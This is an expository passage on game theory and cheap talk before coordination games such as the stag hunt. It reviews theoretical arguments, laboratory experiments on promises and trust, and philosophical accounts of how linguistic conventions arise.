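When firm 1 can speak first, whether talk leads to investment depends on the spillover, x. If x is −1, firm 1 can truthfully announce its cost, and both firms invest when the cost is low. A high-cost firm 1 has no reason to lie, because persuading firm 2 to invest would lower its payoff by 1. If x is +1, a high-cost firm 1 gains 1 from persuading firm 2 to invest, so it too would claim to have a low cost. Firm 2 can no longer believe the claim, and there is no investment in any equilibrium. Raising x from −1 to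 +1 therefore increases what each low-cost firm would get from joint investment from 9 to 11, but also prevents joint investment. Only the spillover to the high-cost firm matters for this result. If that firm lost from firm 2's investment and everyone else gained, talk would still work.

To prove the general result, suppose the listener has two actions, and the speaker prefers the same one whatever her private information and whatever she does herself. If one message made that action more likely than another message did, every speaker would send the first message. So in any equilibrium, all the messages that speakers send must produce the same response, and talk carries no information. A good outcome is still sometimes possible. If the chance of a high cost were below 10 per cent, firm 2 could reasonably invest without hearing anything, and there would be an equilibrium in which low-cost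 firms invested together. Talk still would not help firm 2 tell the two kinds of speaker apart.

Baliga and Morris also give conditions under which the speaker can tell the whole truth. The game must be self-signaling whatever her private information, and she must like the equilibrium that the truth leads to. A low-cost firm 1 with a spillover of −11, for instance, would get −1 from joint investment, so it would pretend to have a high cost to ensure that neither firm invested.

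The negative result is hard to extend. If the listener has more than two actions, some information can get through even when all speakers rank those actions the same way, although Baliga and Morris call this kind of communication very fragile. Information can also get through when both players speak. In their example, x is 1 and each firm privately knows its own cost, which is 10, 90 or 110 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Firms with a cost of 90 send one message, and the others send another. If the messages differ, neither firm invests. If they match, each firm invests unless its cost is 110.

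A firm with a cost of 110 still wants the other to invest, so it sends the same message as the firms with a cost of 10. That message gets the other firm to invest half the time, compared with a third of the time for the alternative. The firms with a cost of 10 can tolerate this because they need only a 10 per cent chance that their partner will invest. The firms with a cost of 90 need a 90 per cent chance. They could never invest without talk, because one firm in six has a cost of 110, but the messages let them identify each other with certainty. This solution depends on speakers who differ in how much risk they can accept, and Artemis and Calliope do not.

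Baliga and Morris think intuitions about credibility are hard to formalise when players have no private information, and Schlag and Vida disagree. Private costs change the problem. If Artemis hunts hares in the stag hunt, she does so by choice and could choose differently if she expected Calliope to trust her, whereas a firm with a cost of 110 will not invest, whatever it expects. The result shows that talk fails when some speakers could never keep the promise, but it leaves open whether to believe a speaker who could.

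### What the literal meaning of words can do

Lo returns to games without private information and adds an assumption about language. One player speaks, and both know that the listener will never reverse the meanings of the messages. He may take them literally or ignore them, but he won't respond to "opera" by going to the fight and to "fight" by going to the opera. Lo then deletes every weakly dominated plan. A plan is weakly dominated if some alternative does at least as well whatever the other player does, and better in at least one case. Deleting plans can make others weakly dominated in the smaller game, so Lo repeats the step until there are none left to delete.

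In this battle of the sexes game, Pat is the speaker. Each of Pat's plans combines a message with an action. The table shows Pat's payoff from each plan against each way Chris might respond.

| Pat's plan | Chris always goes to the opera | Chris always goes to the fight | Chris takes Pat literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "opera", go to the opera | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Say "fight", go to the opera | 2 | 0 | 0 |
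| Say "fight", go to the fight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Say "opera", go to the fight | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Pat is going to the opera, saying "opera" is never worse than saying "fight", and it is better if Chris is listening. The same is true of saying "fight" if Pat is going to the fight, so the first round deletes both plans in which Pat lies. Chris then does best to take Pat literally, because always going to the same event would sometimes leave Chris alone. The second round therefore deletes the two responses that ignore the message. Pat now knows that Chris will follow, and would get 2 at the opera but only 1 at the fight. The only result left is that Pat says "opera" and both go there.

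This argument depends on a shared language. If Chris might take each message to mean the opposite, saying "opera" could be Pat's best way to get company at the fight. Neither lie would then be dominated, so the deletion could not begin.

Lo's investment game has the same structure as the stag hunt. If both players invest, each gets 2. If neither invests, each gets 0. If only one invests, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. The listener again knows what "invest" and "not" mean and never swaps their meanings.

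| Speaker's plan | Listener always invests | Listener never invests | Listener takes the message literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "invest", invest | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Say "not", invest | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Say "not", do not invest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "invest", do not invest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This time the first round deletes the honest plan of saying "not" and then not investing, because a speaker who doesn't intend to invest is never worse off saying "invest" and gains 1 if the listener takes her literally. It also deletes the plan of saying "not" and then investing. Every remaining plan begins with saying "invest", so the listener can't infer from the message what the speaker will do. He should invest if he is optimistic that she will, and stay out if he is pessimistic. Her choice similarly depends on whether she expects him to respond by investing. No other plan is dominated, so the process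 stops with all four combinations of actions still possible, including the two in which one player invests alone.

Talk fails in Lo's game because a speaker who stays out still wants the listener to invest. Extreme risk doesn't cause the failure, since investing is the better choice whenever the other player is more likely than not to invest, a much lower threshold than the 7/8 in Aumann's stag hunt.

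Lo proves a general version of each result, for games in which any change in one player's action changes both players' payoffs. If the game is self-committing and self-signaling, the speaker always gets the best payoff she could have secured by committing to an action before the listener responded. If the game is self-committing but the speaker's ranking of the listener's actions doesn't depend on her own action, talk rules out none of the outcomes that rational players could justify. Lo concludes that one-sided talk can guarantee coordination only if the promise is self-signaling. This is weaker than Aumann's claim that talk has no effect, since joint investment remains a possible outcome.

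Talk can also be believable in part. Lo describes a couple choosing between the opera, a club and staying at home. The listener wants to be where the speaker is, while the speaker wants them both to go out, but to different places. If both go out, each gets either 2 or 4. If both stay at home, each gets 1, and if only one goes out, they get nothing. The speaker leaves the message "Go out tonight, and go to the opera." The listener can rely on the first half, because she would want him to go out only if she were going out herself, but not on the second, because she may be trying to send him to the wrong place. Deletion leads both of them to go out, which guarantees each at least 2, but doesn't settle where they go.

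Lo gets this result by assuming that a listener who ignores the difference between going out and staying at home also ignores finer details, such as where to go. Schlag and Vida find her conditions on language intricate and hard to interpret. The criticism is partly fair for layered messages like this one, but the investment game needs only the assumption that listeners don't take plain words to mean their opposite.

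Lo reaches a different conclusion about the stag hunt from Schlag and Vida because Lo allows a listener to understand a message and ignore it. Suppose we remove the column for the listener who never invests. Saying "invest" and investing then gives the speaker a payoff of 2 in both remaining columns, more than any plan that involves staying out, so the speaker would invest and joint investment would follow. But knowing what words mean gives us no reason to remove that column, so even a perfect shared language doesn't solve the problem of trust.

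### When a hare hunter does not care

Aumann's objection depends on one payoff in the stag hunt, the 8 that a hare hunter gets when the other hunter goes after the stag. If we lower that payoff and keep the others fixed, the objection stops applying well before hunting stag becomes safe.

| Hare hunter's payoff if the other hunts stag | What a hare hunter wants the other to hunt | Chance of stag above which hunting stag is better |
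|---|---|---|
| 8 | Stag | 87.5% |
| 7 | Does not care | 77.8% |
| 6 | Hares | 70% |

The payoff from hunting hares while the other hunter goes after stag might be 6 if the noise of the stag hunt frightened the hares away. A hare hunter would then want the other to hunt hares too, and would have no reason to promise to hunt stag. Lo's method of deletion leaves only one outcome, in which Artemis promises to hunt stag and both hunters do. Both hunting hares is still the risk-dominant equilibrium, so a promise can be credible even when the promised action is the riskier one.

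When the payoff is exactly 7, an Artemis who hunts hares gets the same amount whatever Calliope does. Clark and colleagues point out that Aumann's argument does not apply to such games, because she gains nothing by misleading Calliope. She gains nothing by being honest either, and Lo's general results exclude such ties. Applying the deletion method anyway doesn't guarantee the stag, since an indifferent hare hunter might still say "stag". But even a faint dislike of lying would break the tie. Only stag hunters would then promise stag, so Calliope could believe the promise, and Artemis would do best to make it and keep it. In Aumann's version, a successful lie gains a hare hunter a full point, so a faint dislike of lying would not stop her.

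## What happens when people talk before a coordination game?

If Aumann is right, Artemis's promise to hunt stag should not make Calliope more likely to hunt one. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to play games like the stag hunt, some with a round of messages first and some without. In most of these experiments, the volunteers play many rounds with changing, anonymous partners, so nobody can earn a reputation for keeping promises.

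All the volunteers could understand the messages, which were either sentences such as "I intend to choose 1" or numbers that matched the available actions, so these experiments are evidence about the trust problem only. The instructions used neutral labels like 1 and 2, but "risky" (stag) and "safe" (hare) are easier to follow. The outcome is efficient when both players choose the risky action.

### Talk as reassurance

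In one game in *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), two players each chose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action earned 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky action earned 1,000 points if both players chose it and nothing if only one did, so it was the better choice only if the other player had a more than 4/5 chance of choosing it.

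Each session had 22 rounds. In the last 11, pairs who could not talk never reached the efficient outcome. When one player could announce an intention, 53 per cent of pairs reached it, and when both could, 90 per cent did. Charness, who obtained the full data, reports that in the first 11 rounds the rate was 10 per cent without talk and 65 per cent with one speaker. Experience therefore made people more cautious when neither or only one of them could talk.

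Crawford interprets the messages as reassurance that the sender will take the risk. If only one player sends a message, the receiver is reassured, but the sender gets no reassurance in return.

Aumann's argument has little force in this game, because a player who intends to play safe gains nothing by lying.

### Giving the speaker a reason to lie

Clark and colleagues therefore compared this game with one in which players gain by lying. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester for eight sessions, half in 1994 and half in 1996. Each person played ten rounds by computer, each against a different opponent. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and were told they did not have to keep to it. Clark and colleagues later ran two more sessions with a third game, in which a player who makes the safe choice prefers that their partner make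 it too.

| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the risk | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Playing safe when the other takes the risk | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Both play safe | 800 each | 700 each | 900 each |
| Taking the risk alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a risky partner above which risk is better | 80% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Announcements of the risky action | 85.5% | 81% | 51.5% |
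| Mutual promises that both players kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 | 18 of 25 |

Game I is Cooper and colleagues' game. Game II has the same structure as Aumann's stag hunt, including the threshold of 7/8. Without talk, people in both games mostly settled on the safe action. Talk raised the share of efficient outcomes from 2 to 70 per cent in Game I, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in Game II.

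People made the promise about equally often in the two games, so the difference came from how often they kept it. When both players had promised to take the risk, each did so 96 per cent of the time in Game I and about half the time in Game II. Both kept the promise a quarter of the time in Game II, as expected if each player kept it half the time independently of the other.

Aumann's claim that talk has no effect is too strong even for Game II, because the increase in risky choices was statistically significant. But the increase did not benefit the players. The share of pairs in which only one player took the risk rose from 27 to 47 per cent. We calculate from these shares that the average payoff in Game II fell slightly, from about 649 points without talk to 638 with it, while in Game I it rose from 684 to about 886. Clark and colleagues calculate that the most profitable plan in Game II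 was to promise the risky action and then play safe.

These results fit Aumann's explanation, but the risky action also requires more confidence in the partner in Game II. It is worth taking if the chance that the partner will take it too is above 4/5 in Game I, but that chance must be above 7/8 in Game II. Someone who thought promises were 85 per cent reliable should therefore take the risk in Game I but not in Game II, even if she had never considered that her partner might gain by lying. The incentive to lie and the higher threshold would push the results in the same direction, so comparing the two games cannot separate their effects. A version of Game I in which the safe action always paid 875 would remove the reason to lie and match Game II's threshold of 7/8, although it would also make the efficient outcome less attractive.

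In Game III, only 25 of the 100 pairs exchanged promises to take the risk. In another 22 pairs, both players announced the safe action, and 21 of those pairs carried it out. If only credibility mattered, talk should have worked best in this game, because it has the lowest threshold and a player who intends to play safe has a reason to say so. But Clark and colleagues point out that both playing safe already paid 900, so the pair could gain only another 100, and given how players behaved, the best announcement was the safe one. They estimate that announcing the risky action would become better if the safe payoff fell below about 850. Lo's deletion argument predicts the efficient outcome in a game like this, but only when a single player speaks, because with two speakers each has to worry about what the other will announce.

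### The same promise with one speaker

Charness tested Aumann's argument in Barcelona and got a very different result. The experiment had 252 participants, and those in the main sessions played ten rounds of a stag hunt. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each pair marked a slip of paper that read "I intend to play A or B". The experimenters delivered the slip, and then both players chose. Charness used three sets of payoffs, including Aumann's multiplied by ten, and all three gave a player who planned to play safe a reason to lie.

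In the three versions, the risky choice was worth making if the chance that the partner would also make it was at least 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8, and the share of efficient outcomes was 84, 88 and 86 per cent respectively. The threshold therefore made no visible difference in Barcelona. Charness also ran several comparison treatments, including reruns of games with the Manchester payoffs and one speaker.

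| Treatment | Speaker announced the risky or cooperative action | Speaker kept that promise | Both took the risk or cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunts, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunts, message before action | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before action | 79% | 10% | 2% |
| Game II payoffs, message before action | 100% | 89% | 84% |
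| Game I payoffs, message before action | 83% | 97% | 72% |

The prisoner's dilemma tested whether people felt bound by what they had written down, and they did not. Most speakers promised to cooperate, but about nine in ten of them broke the promise, as listeners expected. The high rate of kept promises in the stag hunt must therefore be due partly to the payoffs, which make it worthwhile to keep a promise that the listener believes.

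The two reruns show that Aumann was right about the incentive to lie. With the Game II payoffs, where speakers can gain by lying, they played safe 13 times, each time after promising to take the risk. With the Game I payoffs, where lying gains nothing, they played safe 23 times and had said they would in 20 of those cases. But few speakers wanted to play safe, so a promise to take the risk was still good evidence of what the speaker would do.

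With Aumann's own payoffs, however, speakers kept their promises barely often enough for listeners to rely on them. They kept 79 of 89, or 88.8 per cent, and the risky action is the listener's better reply on average only if that rate is above 87.5 per cent. Two more broken promises would have made the safe action better. Listeners took the risk 85 times out of 89, so they were more confident than the odds alone justified, and their confidence helped make the promises worth keeping.

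Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that Aumann's argument is stronger when the speaker chooses an action before sending the message. In this treatment, speakers filled in their decision sheets first, and the listeners knew it. The share of efficient outcomes was 38 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the same payoffs when the message came first and 13 per cent with no message.

The average hides large differences between groups. Charness had divided the players into groups of six who met only each other. Of the six groups in this treatment, two took the risk almost all the time, two soon played safe almost all the time, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. In one group, all 60 choices that followed a promise were risky, while in another only 3 of 46 were. On the strictest statistical test, which counts each group as one observation, the treatment differs from talk in the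 usual order but not from silence. With only six groups that vary this much, that test is unlikely to detect a small effect, and less strict tests suggest that even a message sent after the decision helps somewhat.

Schlag and Vida's theory roughly predicts this, since in their model only a speaker who is still undecided can guarantee the efficient outcome. But the speaker's payoffs are the same whether the message or the action comes first. Charness suspects that putting the action first makes people notice that the message is self-serving.

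### One message or two?

The payoffs cannot explain why talk worked in Barcelona and mostly failed in Manchester, because Charness got efficient outcomes 84 per cent of the time with the Manchester payoffs. He suggests instead that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that a handwritten promise may carry more weight than a keystroke, and that people in the two places may have had different beliefs about each other.

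Later experiments add a little evidence. Ellingsen and Östling report two, by Duffy and Feltovich (2002) and by Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005). In *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) tested all three forms of communication online with 136 people in the United States, who played 15 rounds. The table gives the share of efficient outcomes in each experiment, using the last half of the rounds for Cooper and colleagues and the last five for Agranov.

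| Experiment | No talk | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, Game I | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Game II | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, three stag hunts | 16% | 86% | – |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 61% | 84% | – |
| Burton, Loomes and Sefton | – | 52% | 34% |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | 20% | 90% | 51% |

Talk increased efficient play in every experiment that compared it with silence. The results are mixed on whether a second speaker helps, and the payoffs differ enough between experiments that small gaps in results don't mean much.

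Agranov's results count against the handwriting explanation, since 90 per cent of pairs with one speaker reached the efficient outcome while communicating through a web page. They also show one way a second speaker can make coordination harder. A single speaker proposed the risky action 92 per cent of the time, and both players then almost always took it. With two speakers, both proposed it in only 62 per cent of pairs, and people took the risk only if both had proposed it. Mismatched messages accounted for most of the drop in efficient outcomes.

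In Manchester, 65 per cent of pairs in Game II exchanged promises, about the same share as in Agranov's experiment, but only a quarter of those pairs kept them, compared with roughly four-fifths of Agranov's. Two-way talk by itself does not make people break their word, so Charness's third explanation, different beliefs, looks the most likely of the three. A few broken promises in early rounds also reinforce such beliefs by making later promises less credible. Cooper and colleagues and Burton and colleagues both found large differences between sessions, but the two Manchester sessions with talk in Game II gave similar results in different years, so bad luck in one group is an unlikely explanation.

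Agranov focused on a second version of the game, in which only one player gained from moving to the efficient outcome. The total payoff in each equilibrium was the same as in the first version. Without talk, 2 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome, and talk raised this only to 27 per cent with one speaker and 28 per cent with two. Speakers proposed it less often. The player who stood to gain proposed it 38 per cent of the time when speaking alone, and the player who did not gain proposed it 48 per cent of the time. So people seem reluctant to propose an unequal outcome, even one that would not lower their partner's equilibrium payoff.

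When the players want different equilibria, letting both speak clearly produces less coordination than letting only one speak. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) compared the two arrangements. Crawford reports that pairs coordinated 41 per cent of the time without talk, 95 per cent with one speaker and 55 per cent with two. Three rounds of two-way talk raised the last figure to 63 per cent. With one speaker, pairs nearly always played the equilibrium the speaker preferred. Crawford finds these numbers very close to predictions based on Farrell's theory.

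A message from someone outside the game can also help players coordinate. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which the experimenters publicly suggested one of several equilibria. When the options were equally good and fair, a suggestion raised coordination from 40 to 98 per cent. Players followed suggestions of an unfair equilibrium only 16 per cent of the time, so even a clear message from a neutral source has to propose something both players find acceptable.

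### Thinking only a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling use the level-k model, a theory of limited reasoning, to explain why talk works. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. Studies of other games mostly find people at levels 1 to 3, and level-0 players may exist only in other people's imaginations. Ellingsen and Östling add that a player who knows what she will do, and has nothing to gain by lying about it, tells the truth.

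Suppose only Artemis speaks before she and Calliope play Aumann's stag hunt. At level 1, Artemis thinks Calliope will choose at random regardless of what she hears. Artemis therefore hunts hares, the better choice against a random partner, and says so, because a lie would gain her nothing. A level-1 Calliope assumes that Artemis has picked an action at random and is reporting it honestly, so she believes whatever Artemis says.

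A level-2 Artemis expects to meet this trusting listener, so she promises to hunt stag and does so, since that earns her 9 rather than 8. A level-2 Calliope expects to hear "hare". If she hears "stag" instead, she concludes that she has met an honest level-0 player and hunts stag too. Players at higher levels do the same. Every player who promises to hunt stag does so, and every listener at level 1 or above is right to believe the promise.

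Aumann's conclusion doesn't hold in the model because no speaker in it is like his liar, who thinks that she might be believed but probably won't be. A level-1 speaker is sure that Calliope will ignore her, and speakers at higher levels are sure that Calliope will believe them. Ellingsen and Östling show that without the small preference for honesty, talk has no effect in their model.

If both hunters speak, a level-1 player follows the other's message. She doesn't know what she will do when she sends her own message, so it is random. A level-2 player expects to meet a level-1 player, so she says "stag" and hunts stag whatever she hears. Two level-1 players end up in each of the four outcomes equally often, and every other pair hunts stag.

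If a share s of players are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2 or above, the share of efficient outcomes is 1 − s with one speaker and 1 − ¾s² with two. When s is 47 per cent, these shares are 53 and 83 per cent, close to the 53 and 90 per cent that Cooper and colleagues found. But the formulas imply that two speakers never produce a smaller share of efficient outcomes than one, and both Burton and colleagues and Agranov found that they did.

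Two other findings are hard to reconcile with the model. It predicts the same behaviour in Clark and colleagues' Games I and II, because players at each level make the same decision in both when they compare the payoffs. It also predicts that in one-way talk nobody will promise the risky action and then play safe, but 13 speakers did so in Charness's rerun of Game II. However, the model describes how people play a game for the first time, and these experiments mostly measure people who have played it repeatedly.

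Burton and colleagues asked some of their subjects for complete plans. The most common plan was to say "stag", then hunt stag if the other player also said "stag" and hares otherwise. In the level-k model, only half of the level-1 players would do this. Most players would do it in the cognitive hierarchy model, a related theory in which each player expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels and so never rules out an honest level-0 partner. The plan describes 92 per cent of choices in Clark and colleagues' Game I but only 57.5 per cent in Game II. The cognitive hierarchy model therefore accounts for how people talk better than the level-k model does, but it doesn't explain why a reason to lie matters so much.

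### Nine players and one weak link

A promise from one partner may be enough for two hunters, but in a large group everyone may have to trust everyone else. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied groups of nine who stayed together for eight rounds. In each round, every player chose a number from 1 to 7. In some sessions, players first sent a number as a message, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number before choosing.

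In the minimum game, a player's payoff in dollars was 0.60, plus 0.20 times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 0.10 times her own number. If all nine chose 7, each got $1.30, and if all nine chose 1, each got $0.70. A player who chose 7 when anyone else chose 1 got only $0.10. In the median game, payoffs depended on the middle number instead, so a single cautious player could not spoil the result for the rest.

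Aumann's objection applies to the minimum game, because a player always does at least as well when the others choose higher numbers, whatever she plans to choose. It is weaker in the median game, where someone who plans to choose 4 would not want to raise the median to 7.

By the end, a majority of the group chose 7 in two of eight median-game sessions without messages and in seven of eight with them. In the minimum game, a majority did so in none of four sessions without messages and in six of eight with them. A majority is a weak standard in the minimum game, since one low number reduces everybody's payoff, but earnings followed a similar pattern. Average earnings over the eight rounds were between $4.23 and $4.90 in the sessions without messages, while six of the eight sessions with messages averaged more than $7 and one reached the maximum of $10.40.

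Messages in the minimum game seem to have helped mainly by keeping players coordinated after the first round. About 80 per cent of players chose 7 in that round with or without messages, so talk did not make people more ambitious at the start. In three of the four silent sessions, one person chose 1 in the first round and the others quickly lowered their numbers.

The success is surprising given how reliable the promises had to be. Suppose the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all eight of them choose 7 is above one half. If they decide independently, each must choose 7 with a probability of about 92 per cent. In the first round, 86 per cent of the people who announced 7 chose it, which would not be enough. But players who break their promise may choose 5 or 6 instead of 1, and then the others lose much less.

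Talk failed in two of the minimum sessions. One group ended at the worst equilibrium, and the other settled around 4 and 5. In these sessions many players announced 7 and then chose something lower, as Aumann would expect. Others announced a low number and chose it, although announcing it could only hurt them, by discouraging the rest. Blume and Ortmann suggest that these players did not want to mislead the others into a loss.

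### Making promises firmer

Several experiments have tried to make messages more believable. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before a coordination game with communication. Coordination rose by nearly 50 per cent, speakers' messages became more truthful, and listeners trusted them more. The oath did not change the payoffs, so a purely self-interested player would have had as much reason to lie as before.

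*Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, by Hallers-Haalboom, de Jaegher and colleagues (2025), found that talk helped even when students had to discover the payoffs of a stag hunt through repeated play. The form of the conversation matters too. In *Managerial leadership, truth-telling, and efficient coordination* (2025), groups did better than the safe outcome on average only when a manager controlled the decision and all three members could chat freely, and people then rarely lied about their private information. Most of the stag hunt experiments allowed only a fixed sentence or a number, so they may understate how much open conversation can help.

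Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, studied a minimum-effort game, which poses the same kind of weak-link problem as Blume and Ortmann's minimum game. They let players gradually commit to what they said, so the messages partly bound the speaker and were not cheap talk. In theory, gradual commitment leaves the efficient outcome as the only prediction, which costless talk cannot do. In the experiment, it also produced higher payoffs and more efficient play than several kinds of non-binding communication.

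## If meaning is itself a convention, how can talk get started?

Everyone in these experiments could understand the messages, but suppose that Susan and Roberto can't. Each has four buttons marked \*, #, & and $, and when one presses a button, the same mark appears on the other's screen. They still want to meet at one of four equally good restaurants, but neither knows which mark the other would use for which restaurant.

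The players need a code that matches each mark to a restaurant. The first mark can stand for any of the four restaurants, the next for any of the remaining three, and so on, which gives 4! = 24 codes, or n! for n marks and n places. If both players use the same code, neither would gain by switching, so choosing a code is a coordination game like choosing a restaurant, but with 24 equally good equilibria instead of four.

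Talking about the code first would not help the players, because they would need another code for that conversation. With one message for each of the 24 codes, they could pair the messages with the codes in 24! ways, or about 6 × 10²³. Choosing among those by talking would require a third code, and so on. The players can settle a choice by talking only if they have already settled an earlier one in some other way.

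The job applicant Sally has the same problem. She could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, or the reverse, and either code would serve her equally well. If she can use any two words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are nearly 400 million possible codes. An employer who shared no language with Sally would have no reason to pick one over another, so he could reasonably ignore what she said. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, he would then always give her the undemanding job, and her average payoff would be 0.5 instead of the 1.5 she gets when he understands her.

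A different regress arises when players share a code but their messages may get lost, because each acknowledgement must itself be acknowledged. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) argues that no finite number of steps of "he knows that she knows" is enough for safe coordination. A channel that never failed would end this regress, but Susan and Roberto would still have no code.

### What a single message is worth

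Suppose Roberto sees & on his screen and thinks every code equally likely. If & stands for Eatery 2, the other n − 1 marks can be matched to the other n − 1 places in (n − 1)! ways. The share of codes in which & stands for Eatery 2 is therefore (n − 1)!/n!, which is 1/n. The same is true of every other place, so wherever he goes, he has a 1/n chance of finding Susan, the same chance as if they had both chosen at random without any message.

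We can check this for four restaurants by fixing Susan's code and going through all 24 that Roberto might use.

| Marks that mean the same in both codes | Number of codes | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 1 | 8 | 25% |
| 0 | 9 | 0% |

If two codes agree on three marks, they must also agree on the fourth. The average chance of meeting is 25 per cent.

The message is just as useless if Roberto has a hunch about where Susan is going. Say he is 70 per cent sure she will choose Eatery 2. If all codes are equally likely, she is as likely to send & when going there as when going anywhere else, so seeing & should leave him 70 per cent sure.

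The result changes if both players lean towards the same code. Suppose there are two marks and two restaurants, and each player has an 80 per cent chance of finding the same one of the two possible codes more natural. If each uses the code that seems more natural, their codes match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. If they also know about this shared tendency, they should both use the more popular code, and then they will always meet. Susan doesn't need a complete code. If both players know only that $ stands for Eatery 3, she can send $ and go there.

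Artemis and Calliope need less than that. They can already see from the payoffs which equilibrium to aim for. If Artemis makes a deliberate but unfamiliar signal, Calliope can reasonably guess that it is a proposal to hunt stag, because Artemis has nothing to gain by proposing hare. But Artemis would want to make the same proposal even if she intended to hunt hare, so Calliope still can't tell whether to trust her.

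A little doubt about the meaning can matter when trust is barely sufficient. If Calliope is 95 per cent sure that the signal means stag, and 92 per cent sure that Artemis would keep such a promise, she can be only about 87.4 per cent sure of both, which is just below the 87.5 per cent threshold in Aumann's game.

### Could people have agreed on a language?

Philosophers met this regress when they asked how language began. The meanings of words seem conventional, since English speakers could have used "cow" for wolves. But if a convention is an agreement, people would have needed words to make the first one. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Bertrand Russell (1921) ridiculed the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing what to call a cow. He thought such a meeting was as mythical as the social contract with which Hobbes and Rousseau explained the origin of government. He concluded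 that words must have acquired their meanings by some natural process, though nobody yet knew what it was.

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar difficulty about logic in *Truth by Convention* (1936). If conventions give words like "if", "not" and "every" their meaning, nobody could state those conventions without using the same words, so they could be communicated only to people who already understood them. Quine considered the reply that people adopt conventions through their behavior and put them into words later, just as they speak before anyone writes a grammar. He granted that this fits what people do, but he doubted that it explains anything. When English speakers agree that "Cambridge" will mean the one in England unless they say otherwise, we can see what the convention does. If nobody could have stated a convention before adopting it, it is hard to distinguish people who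 follow it from people who merely behave alike, and "convention" may be no more than "an idle label". Quine later asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007).

Most new codes do begin with an agreement, because the people who need them already have a language. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of scuba divers, who must agree on a small vocabulary of hand signs with precise meanings, which they can do by talking before they get into the water. Russell and Quine were asking about people who have no language in which to make such an agreement.

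The philosopher David Lewis (1969) set out to answer Quine in *Convention*. He argued that an agreement helps people coordinate by giving them matching expectations. If Susan and Roberto make an appointment, each expects the other to turn up, expects the other to expect it, and so on for a few steps. Anything else that produced the same expectations would work as well.

A convention may start from salience, meaning that one option stands out in a way everybody notices. It may also start from precedent, which makes an option stand out because it worked last time. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Both people wanted to resume the call, which required one to ring back and the other to wait. Residents soon came to expect the original caller to ring back, though a rule that the older person should do so would have worked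 almost as well.

Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring coordination problem that everyone follows, expects everyone else to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. This definition gives Quine's label some explanatory force. The people of Oberlin followed their rule because they expected others to, and would have followed a different rule if they had expected others to follow that one. They did not need to agree on the rule or be able to state it.

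Lewis applied the same analysis to signals. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, explain it using his example of Paul Revere and the sexton of Boston's Old North Church. Revere must organise the militia's defences against British troops, while the sexton watches to see which way they are coming. The sexton can hang one or two lanterns in the belfry, and each man has two possible codes.

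| | Revere reads one lantern as land, two as sea | Revere reads one lantern as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the meeting game with two places. Once the men expect each other to use the same code, the lanterns have a meaning, and Lewis can explain it without first assuming that signals mean anything. The meaning is rough, because nothing in the game determines whether one lantern is a report that the British are coming by land or an order to defend the land route. Revere would do the same thing in either case, so the difference doesn't affect coordination.

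In Longfellow's poem about that night, Revere arranges the code with a friend beforehand, in English. Lewis explains how two people might manage without that conversation. They could get it right the first time by luck, or because they tend to notice the same things, then see that it worked and do the same again. Lepore and Stone conclude that his definition avoids the regress of codes about codes because it doesn't require an explicit agreement.

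### What precedent can do for strangers

Lewis's answer explains how a population could come to have a language, but it is much less helpful for two strangers who play only once. He defines conventions for situations that recur, and Susan and Roberto have no earlier round to go by. Without salience, they can only guess, with a 1/n chance of coordinating.

Susan and Roberto could rely on other people's precedents. Lewis observes that an American driver expects an oncoming stranger to keep to the right because both have seen thousands of cars do so, though not necessarily the same ones. A precedent can even be fictional. If Roberto once told Susan a story about friends who lost each other on the subway and met again at Charles Street, they might both go to Charles Street if they lose each other on the subway. But both examples depend on a shared past or a shared society. If Susan and Roberto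 came from the same population, and it used \* for a particular restaurant, they would already have a common code.

Precedents can also be ambiguous. Suppose Susan rang Roberto yesterday, the line went dead, and she rang back. Today Roberto rings Susan and the line goes dead again. Susan might ring back because she did yesterday, or Roberto might because yesterday the original caller did. Lewis notes that any new situation resembles an old one in countless ways, and that precedents work only because people mostly notice the same resemblances. Similarly, if Susan sends & and the two happen to meet at Eatery 2, & might mean that restaurant or whichever one is nearest to her office. Players can sort this out over repeated meetings, which strangers who meet once don't have.

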